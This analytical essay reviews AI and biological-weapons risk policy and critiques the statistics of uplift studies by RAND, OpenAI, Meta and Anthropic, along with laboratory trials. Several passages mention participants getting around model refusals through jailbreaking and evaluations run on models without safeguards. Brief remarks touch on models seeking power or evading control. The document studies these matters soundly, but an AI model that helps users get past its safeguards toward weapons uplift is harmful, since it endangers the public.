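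The example also appealed to both American parties. The official record of Amodei's hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists three Democrats and two Republicans present, and Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reported concern in both parties. The four senators who proposed rules against AI-assisted weapons in 2024 also included members of both parties. Vice President Kamala Harris warned that AI-enabled biological weapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity", as quoted in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) from CNAS, another Washington think tank.

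Finally, evaluators could start work immediately. They could ask a model biology questions and compare its answers with those of experts. They could also measure uplift by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks. But nobody can run a conclusive experiment, because it would mean making and releasing a weapon, so evaluators have to infer the risk from these indirect tests.

### What the advocates said their reasons were

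These advantages help explain why the example spread, but they do not show that anyone chose it for political reasons. The advocates' own writing may show why they used it.

Amodei came closest to making the political argument openly. He told the senators that long-term risks were hard to address through policy because they were so abstract and distant, and that it might be best to tackle them indirectly, through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". He wanted testing to give top priority to national security risks, such as biological weapons, because they were both near and severe. He suggested that the same testing regime could begin to measure whether autonomous systems could escape control.

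Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea behind company safety frameworks in 2023, used chemical and biological weapons as his main example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He described such policies as "if-then commitments", which regulators could also enforce. In his example, the dangerous capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. As an illustration, he suggested a chance above 10% for someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months.

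If a model could do this, the developer would have to make sure determined users could not get such advice from it and terrorists were highly unlikely to steal its weights. A developer that could not meet both conditions would not be allowed to release the model, or even store it. Karnofsky thought such a commitment could appeal to people who disagreed about AI. Those who expected the capability soon would get protections soon, while those who never expected it would be agreeing to little more than tests.

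That is a political argument for if-then commitments, but Karnofsky did not say he chose biology to win support for work on other dangers. He called it a commonly discussed risk and said he wanted a relatively clear example, free of the commercial and legal aims that can shape a company's own policy. In 2025, Anthropic also cited the danger itself, saying that a virus can spread far beyond its first target and that advances in biotechnology have made the necessary materials easier to get. Critics have suggested other motives, including commercial self-interest, but none of these texts states such a motive.

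### Does a clear problem crowd out an obscure one?

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argued that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but may well release it despite a problem they don't understand. On this argument, solving the problems leaders understand brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the others. Dai concluded that work on problems leaders easily understand has low or even negative value for preventing existential catastrophe, and that the most important task is to make obscure problems easier to understand.

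Dai did not mention biology, but one reader commented that the post had made them care slightly less about protecting against AI-related CBRN threats. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists neglected problems such as the concentration of resources and power after very advanced AI arrives, and the human tendency to overlook risks while trying to do good.

The release of Claude Opus 4 fits Dai's account in one respect. Anthropic built the protections it had promised, including filters aimed narrowly at CBRN weapons, and released the model. The filters presumably reduced the risk of CBRN misuse, but they did little about anything the model might do without a malicious user.

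But the argument depends on leaders waiting for legible problems to be solved, and several readers doubted that they do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release models regardless, solving a legible problem makes those models safer without hastening their release. Another reply, which Dai attributed to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that work on an obvious problem sometimes builds the knowledge and skills needed for a less obvious one.

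Karnofsky made a similar point about tools and institutions, writing that strong security for model weights helps against many threats, and probably against some that nobody has thought of yet. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) applied the same if-then method to cyberattacks, mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. But Karnofsky also listed a protection that cannot simply be carried over from biology, which is assurance that a model will not seek power against its developers' wishes. He described the science of detecting and controlling such behaviour as young, and said it was uncertain when it would be reliable.

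### What followed

The most direct result for biology was a set of synthetic DNA screening rules, which officials issued in 2024 because President Biden's order had called for them. After revoking the order in January 2025, President Trump told officials to revise the rules by that August, but they missed the deadline by more than a year.

Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the White House biosecurity team, which had grown to as many as 30 people under Biden, later shrank until at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. Agreement between the parties had not protected even the biological programmes. The administration became more willing to oversee AI in the spring of 2026, mainly because a new generation of models could hack into computer networks.

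The revised policy finally came out on 5 November 2026. For the first time, it requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check their customers and screen orders. It takes effect in stages over 340 days. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt, the MIT researcher behind the classroom exercise, welcomed the policy but objected that it covers only researchers with federal funding. Another expert, Gigi Gronvall, noted that it leaves out machines already in use. The government also assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to make the policy work without giving it enough money to do so.

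Congress could extend DNA screening beyond federal grantees, and the text for doing so already exists, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributed screening's unusually broad support partly to security concerns in both parties and to companies that want the requirements written into law. There are also many proposals, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has a 15-page appendix on legislative proposals about biosecurity and AI.

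The revocation also ended companies' legal duty to report tests for both weapons and self-replication, which matters more for the idea that addressing biology first would help in dealing with other dangers. Trump's June 2026 order brought back some similar tasks, but for cybersecurity. Companies may voluntarily let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and officials decide which models qualify based on their cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. None of the tasks it lists from the order concerns self-replication or evasion of control, although a separate memorandum calls for AI used in national security to be "steerable, and controllable".

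The testing institutes have lasted better. The UK and US governments both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, for reasons that went well beyond biology. The American institute was part of NIST, the agency Amodei had recommended for this work. NIST later signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not cover every leading company or require test results to be published.

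Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the UK institute became the AI Security Institute. It kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, added a team on criminal misuse, and stopped focusing on bias and freedom of speech. It also continued its research on keeping AI systems under control. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with instructions to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

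Testing before release continued after both changes, and Anthropic wrote that September that it had benefited from such tests with both bodies. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* proposed that CAISI also test specialised biological design tools, with help from the international network of institutes. The UK institute's work gives some support to Amodei's idea of practice, because it covers both weapons and loss of control. The US institute's instructions still explicitly included biology and cybersecurity, but not loss of control.

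## What did the 2024 studies of AI help with biological attacks find?

The 2024 studies found no large benefit from AI in planning biological attacks, but the two best-known were too small to rule out a modest one. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, and OpenAI both published results that January. Both studies compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, which the MIT classroom exercise of 2023 had not done. RAND's teams wrote slightly worse plans with AI than without it. OpenAI's participants gave slightly better answers with AI, and critics disputed the company's statement that the improvement was not statistically significant.

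### Attack plans with and without AI

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three researchers play groups planning a biological attack. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Twelve main teams took part, three per scenario. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots. RAND did not name the chatbots, which are called model A and model B here. Both were available in the summer of 2023. RAND chose at random which teams got a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write a detailed plan.

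Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 meant a plan was untenable, 4 to 6 problematic, and 7 to 9 satisfactory. The biologists judged whether the biology would work, and the security experts judged whether the operation would. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that a plan that was very weak in either area would score badly overall. For example, one team got 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

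The table shows the combined scores. The last two rows are for three extra teams that RAND assigned to scenario 3.

| | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average of main teams | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| Extra teams with little knowledge of AI or biology | No such team | 2.12 | 1.25 |
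| Extra team skilled with AI | No such team | No such team | 5.24 |

The eight main plans made with AI averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the average of the four made without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64), so the result is not evidence that AI made the plans worse, either.

The teams' scores differed by much more than 0.22 points. The four teams without AI scored from 2.99 to 4.32, and the lowest-scoring of them spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. The model B team in scenario 1 told RAND that it had been getting the information it needed from the chatbot, then got the lowest score of the twelve. How helpful people find a chatbot may therefore be a poor measure of how much it helps them.

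With so much variation and so few teams, the estimate was very imprecise. The difference was 0.22 points, and RAND reports a t-value of 0.49. The t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically differs from the true one by chance, so the standard error was about 0.45 points. With twelve teams, the usual 95% range extends about 2.2 standard errors, or roughly one point, either way. AI's true effect on the average plan could therefore plausibly have been between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 0.8.

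Mouton and colleagues acknowledged they could detect only changes of about one point. They estimated that confirming a difference as small as 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. The arithmetic above gives about sixteen times as many, because quadrupling the number of teams only halves the standard error.

A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3, moving it from untenable to the bottom of the problematic range. That would be a real improvement, but the plan would still be well short of satisfactory. None of the 15 plans scored 7 or higher.

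### Why the chatbots helped so little

The chat logs and interviews suggest different reasons for the two models. Model A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and its users went back to Google. Model B refused less often, but it was slow and sometimes wrong. One team that used it said that once they had checked its answers, "it may be a net neutral".

RAND's result for model A partly reflects the model's safeguards. RAND gave every team some guidance on jailbreaking (getting around a model's refusals), but most of the main teams with model A found jailbreaking hard or got little from it. The study did not include models without safeguards or models trained further for the purpose.

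Mouton and colleagues also cited an experiment in which AI improved the quality of management consultants' work by more than 40% on tasks within its abilities. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants using AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. If planning an attack was beyond the 2023 models, a chatbot could have made a team perform worse. But RAND could not confirm this explanation, and the gap of 0.22 points is so small that it hardly needs explaining.

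Mouton and colleagues pointed out that two problems unrelated to AI could also produce a null result, meaning one with no statistically significant difference, even if the chatbots were capable of dangerous help. The researchers may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, or the rules of the exercise may have kept anyone from writing a good plan.

### The three extra teams

Two of the extra teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Each had a chatbot, and their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15. These scores don't show whether the chatbots made up for any of the missing expertise, because RAND had no similar team without a chatbot. The same people might have done even worse with the internet alone.

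The third extra team scored 5.24, the highest of all. RAND added it after the main teams had trouble getting useful answers. Its members were experts in language models, including how to jailbreak them, but lacked a background in biology or operations. Their score may not show what skilled users can get from a chatbot, because the logs and interviews indicated that jailbreaking had not affected the team's performance. Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of published research.

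The team's score is also hard to compare with the others. Four experts scored its plan instead of eight, without the two-day meeting at which the experts discussed the other plans and revised their scores. Those revisions lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. If this plan's score were half a point lower, it would rank second.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. The scores fit that conclusion, but three teams had no comparison groups, so their scores cannot show how much AI helped them.

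### What GPT-4 added for experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published at the end of January, studied 100 people who worked alone. Fifty were experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly chose half of the experts and half of the students to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The rest had only the internet, which made four groups of 25.

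All participants in OpenAI's study did the same five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks and the marking scheme, and the markers did not know who had used AI. Gryphon had also supplied 18 of the 45 participants in RAND's study, so the two studies are not completely independent. Rocco Casagrande, who had taken a box of test tubes to the White House the year before, co-authored OpenAI's study.

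Accuracy was the most important of OpenAI's five measures, and an answer scored ten if it included every key step. With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, which measured whether the answer also had the necessary details, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI thought the rise in completeness might partly reflect the fact that chatbots write long answers, while people searching the web do not record everything they find.

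GPT-4 did not lead to more original answers, and people did not rate the tasks as easier with it. It also did not save them time, which was a surprise because OpenAI's testers had expected in 2023 that it would.

The experts seemed to gain more than the students, but OpenAI had given the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary version. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. The larger gain among experts could have come from their knowledge, from the less restricted model or from chance, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which.

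### The dispute over significance

OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but this depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, a test gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real effect. OpenAI ran 50 tests, covering five measures on five tasks in two groups of people. If GPT-4 had no effect on anything, two or three of these tests would be expected to look significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 92%.

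OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.001. This prevents most false alarms but makes real effects much easier to miss. With 25 people in each group, a test this strict would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the average by a little more than one standard deviation, which is roughly the distance from the middle of a class to its top sixth.

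Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objected that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. The correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and then report whichever looks interesting. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that people with the model would be more accurate, and could have checked it with a single test of overall accuracy.

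A footnote in OpenAI's own study supports him. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and so made no correction. The footnote gives no p-value, and it is unclear whether it refers to the experts, the students or both.

Marcus was largely right about this. The study's main question was whether GPT-4 gives people better access to dangerous information, and accuracy is the most natural measure of that. OpenAI wrote that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false alarms, but that in a system meant to warn of danger, a missed danger may do far more harm. But choosing total accuracy after seeing the results for five measures raises the chance of a false alarm, which the correction is meant to reduce. It would be better to do as Marcus proposed and repeat the study with more experts and a single preregistered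 test, which the researchers commit to before collecting data.

His other arguments were weaker. OpenAI found that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least eight out of ten with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. But the five results were not independent, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put a few more of the best biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task.

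Marcus also pointed to one task on which 1 of 25 experts reached the mark without GPT-4 and 4 of 25 did with it. He described the experts with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed. The ratio is correct, but it depends on only five people. If these five would have scored highly with or without AI, OpenAI's random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. A split at least that uneven in either direction would happen about 35% of the time. Marcus also picked this striking result from among five tasks, which makes a fluke more likely.

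OpenAI's study suggests that GPT-4 helped somewhat, at least for experts using a version without refusals. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, but "at most" is too strong. The best estimate of the gain was a mild 0.88, and with groups this small the true gain could be larger or smaller.

### Did anyone test novices?

Neither study was a controlled test of true novices, although people sometimes summarise the two as showing that AI does not help novices. RAND's main teams were meant to include at least one person with relevant experience in biology, and RAND had no similar teams working without AI to compare with its two inexperienced teams. OpenAI's students had all studied some biology. They were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had planned, with a median age of 25, and the company warned against drawing strong conclusions about students in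 general from their results.

This is a serious gap, because novices were the main concern of the 2023 proposals. A novice has more to learn than a biologist, so could gain more from a good AI tutor, but is less able to notice when it is wrong. We can't tell which of these matters more from the results for people with some training.

A third study, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, included novices in a controlled comparison. Meta tested teams of two, some of them made up of people with no formal training in the field, and found no significant uplift for teams using Llama 3 compared with teams that had only the internet. However, Meta was testing its own model, and like the other studies, this one covered planning and not laboratory work.

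Outside researchers would have had difficulty doing much better. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a company's study of its own product will always raise suspicions of a conflict of interest. But independent funding doesn't give researchers access to unreleased or modified models, such as the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI's experts used. RAND was independent, but it had to use models that refused many of its questions.

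### How rare biological attacks are

Some of the strongest evidence against the alarm of 2023 was OpenAI's finding that dangerous biological information was easier to find online, even without AI, than its researchers had expected. Because bioterrorism is nevertheless rare, OpenAI inferred that the main obstacles were probably access to a laboratory and the expertise to use one. If so, a chatbot that only makes information easier to find doesn't remove the main obstacles.

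RAND's report cites the Global Terrorism Database, which recorded 36 attacks with a biological weapon out of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. That is 0.017%, or about one in 5,800. The report prints the figure as 0.0001 percent, which is more than a hundred times too low, apparently because RAND rounded the proportion (0.00017) down to 0.0001 and labeled it a percentage. The 36 attacks killed nine people in total, an average of 0.25 per attack, and most killed nobody.

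How much AI could raise the risk depends on why the attacks were so rare. If few terrorists want to use biological weapons, better chatbots will make little difference. If some want to but lack the skill, AI could make attacks more likely by supplying some of it. Mouton and colleagues mention an example of the second case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to carry out a biological attack and, in their account, failed because it did not understand the bacterium it was using.

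The count is also a poor guide to the worst case. Nine deaths in 50 years is very few, but the 2023 proposals were about a single attack that might start a pandemic. The record contains no such attack, but 50 years is probably too short to include an event that happens once in several centuries.

### What a null result can show

RAND's null result is good evidence against a large effect, but not against one too small for the study to detect. If either chatbot had turned unworkable plans into satisfactory ones for most teams, scores would have risen by three or four points, and the study could have detected that even with only twelve teams. The studies are therefore strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 did not give people with some relevant training a great deal of help in planning an attack. They also do not support the sweeping conclusion of the MIT exercise.

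The studies provide much less evidence about small effects. For example, models like GPT-4 could have made biological attacks "slightly easier", as the Bletchley summit concluded, without the effect showing up in studies this small. Neither study defined in advance how large a gain would be dangerous, and OpenAI wrote afterwards that nobody yet knew how to set such a threshold.

Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure. Marcus argued that one competent attacker helped by AI could cause a catastrophe even if AI helped no one else. Small studies are even worse at detecting rare successes than at measuring averages. None of RAND's eleven plans made with AI was satisfactory, but if such teams really succeeded almost a quarter of the time, eleven failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The failures alone therefore don't rule out a success rate that high, though the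 plans' low scores make it hard to believe.

In RAND's report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But they also stated without qualification that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of 2023, and a result with a margin of about a point either way can't establish that. According to Walsh, RAND went further in its press release and denied that language models increased the risk of an attack by a non-state group at all.

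Later that year Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the evidence on whether AI made biological attacks more likely. They concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and conduct an attack, compared with internet access alone. Their table lists OpenAI's study only as finding no statistically significant uplift. It also includes Anthropic's report of "minor uplift" from Claude 3, which gave too little detail to judge whether the effect was significant.

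The review was right that nobody had demonstrated a meaningful increase. But Peppin and colleagues also judged the research immature and its methods limited, which makes it just as hard to show that the models were safe. Their better argument was that getting information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They knew of no experiment testing whether better information from a language model led to success in the later steps.

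That left open the most important question about biological misuse, because a model that could teach laboratory skills would add to those 30,000 people, while one that only improved written plans might not. The results also applied to models that were soon out of date. By December 2025, RAND had published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which reached nearly the opposite conclusion about newer models. Small trials of written plans have continued. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one in which novices used either the new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The difference was again not statistically significant, and the developer treated it as only one piece of evidence about the model's risk.

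## What have experiments since 2025 shown about biological misuse?

Experiments since 2025 have shown that AI greatly helps untrained people answer difficult biology questions, but not that it makes them much better at laboratory work. In the largest trial, novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to finish a series of laboratory tasks, although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. AI also helps biologists with doctorates write better plans, but nobody seems to have published a trial of whether it helps them in the laboratory. The leading companies tightened their safeguards without waiting for clear proof.

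### Better than virologists on paper

Newer models soon far surpassed the chatbots in the 2024 RAND and OpenAI studies. In April 2025 researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and elsewhere published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Each question has a list of statements, and a correct answer must select all the true ones and no others. Someone guessing on a question with five statements would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of being right. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

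That result shows a model's knowledge, which may differ from what an untrained person can get out of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do with AI on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science, and alternated between working with AI and without it over two months. Another 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program, and most of them did a single longer task, either with AI or without. Participants with AI could consult several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

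AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The 95% range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 12% to 27%, so even the low end is more than double the accuracy without AI.

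On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%. The comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

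The best models did better still without a human. On the same molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices with AI. Many of the novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. Their scores therefore depended heavily on what the models knew and are weaker evidence of what the novices had learned. When novices with AI reported being 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, and a confident mistake that loses a few marks on a test can waste weeks in a laboratory.

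AI made no clear difference in one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Everyone had received the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, where AI might have helped most. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is less reliable than the others.

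Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the models' safeguards hardly hindered anyone, because 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. But some participants may have met refusals without mentioning them. The study is also poor evidence about the stricter protections Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4, because only 11% of participants used that model.

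### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The 2024 studies tested only planning and research. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a subject related to biology, so they were newer to laboratory work than to biology.

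Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This avoided one of the main problems with RAND's study, in which some teams went back to Google because the models refused their requests.

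The participants worked alone in 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols and no training except in safety. The five tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

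Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had expected many more to finish, and so had the biologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) who forecast the results.

| Share finishing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
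| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Some of the forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk after the trial, according to a co-author who wrote about it for METR. They had good reason to, since they had expected AI to more than double the success rate. The trial also provided evidence on how much novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about widely. About one in fifteen people in the internet-only group completed the core tasks in eight weeks.

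### Why the trial also suggests a benefit

Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI makes people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. This estimate can be correct even though fewer people finished with AI than without it.

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, the higher of the two. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's is 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

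The estimate of 1.4 uses far more of the data. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, so someone who succeeded at one task and failed at another still counted towards the estimate. The model also allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between people. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The model estimated a 1.42-fold effect on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

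The same model estimated a 1.32-fold effect on finishing all three core tasks. That would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 8.7%, or between six and seven of 77 people. Four actually finished, and a gap of two or three people can easily arise by chance.

The pooled estimate deserves less trust than the main result, because Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished. But the main result is also weak evidence that AI doesn't help. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group, and the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The results suggest that AI helped a little with laboratory work, but they are much stronger evidence against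 an effect as large as forecasters had expected.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group may have been disappointed partly because of how they used the models. For example, 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. However, participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

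In a smaller trial, AI appeared to help more. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They tried to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, the harmless precursor of insulin, over about three days. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference to who succeeded, random assignment would still put at least three of the four successful people in the AI group about 26% of the time.

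Everyone who failed could try again, and one more person in each group then succeeded. That makes four out of five with AI and two out of five without, although the paper gives the second total as three. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the final totals don't show what novices could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues treated the study as a pilot and thought researchers could learn more by watching where people went wrong than by testing for statistical significance. While preparing the trial, for instance, they found that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such observations can help improve a trial, but measuring how much AI helps requires a larger one.

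### Is laboratory skill the real barrier?

The gap between the two kinds of result supports the argument of Peppin and colleagues that information alone is not enough for an attack. They thought people often overlook tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up through practice and demonstration and cannot easily write down. Even the Soviet weapons programme, with a state's resources, found it very difficult to produce new strains of bacteria. Peppin and colleagues adapted a table from the US National Academies that rates the difficulty of making different kinds of pathogen, and none of the ratings was lower than "medium". OpenAI had similarly concluded that year that o1 could not replace the hands-on skills a non-expert would lack.

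The trials of Zhang and Hong are useful to compare because both used models from around the middle of 2025. AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks but had a small effect at best in the laboratory. A regulator who looked only at the Virology Capabilities Test would have greatly overestimated how much these models helped beginners with laboratory work.

But Hong's results do not fit a simple division between knowledge and manual skill. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Assembling DNA proved much harder than expected, and the models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. These are failures of knowledge and analysis, which better models could correct. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*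 (2026), a review, reports that AI agents already outperform the median human expert on computer tasks involving DNA design and laboratory automation.

So part of the barrier that Hong and colleagues measured may disappear as models improve, even if AI never teaches anyone hands-on skills such as pipetting. METR also noted that a trial like this measures the model and its user together, and that it may take months for people to learn to use a new model well or for others to build tools around it. Four new leading models came out during the trial's eight weeks.

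In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work, and tested the tasks separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project. An attacker would have to do all of this without attracting attention. No published trial has measured whether AI helps people obtain equipment and materials, the stage at which screening of DNA orders is meant to stop them.

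### Do trained people gain more?

The 2023 proposals were mostly about non-experts, but there are good reasons to worry about people with some training. Hong and colleagues suggested that a novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while someone who knows the field can do both. A trained person also has less left to learn, so modest help could be enough. On this view, biologists who lack one or two skills are likely to become dangerous with AI long before beginners do.

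*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also distinguishes experts in neighbouring fields, who may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, from experts in exactly the right field, who are more likely to work faster and get help with troubleshooting. The first group may matter more for misuse, because the second could already do most of the work.

OpenAI's 2024 study pointed in this direction, since experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but the experts also had a less restricted version of the model. Company trials since then have found clearer benefits. In Anthropic's 2025 virology trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates who had the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written task as those with only the internet. In 2026 Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. Biologists with AI averaged 64%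 of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference, though even the best plans were not fully viable.

These scores don't show that experts gain more than novices. The novices in Zhang's study more than tripled their accuracy, while the biologists in Anthropic's nearly doubled their scores, but the novices started from only 5% and the tasks were different. Even a large improvement can leave someone far from being able to do any harm. It is more useful to compare who comes closest to a workable plan, and the biologists have an obvious advantage there.

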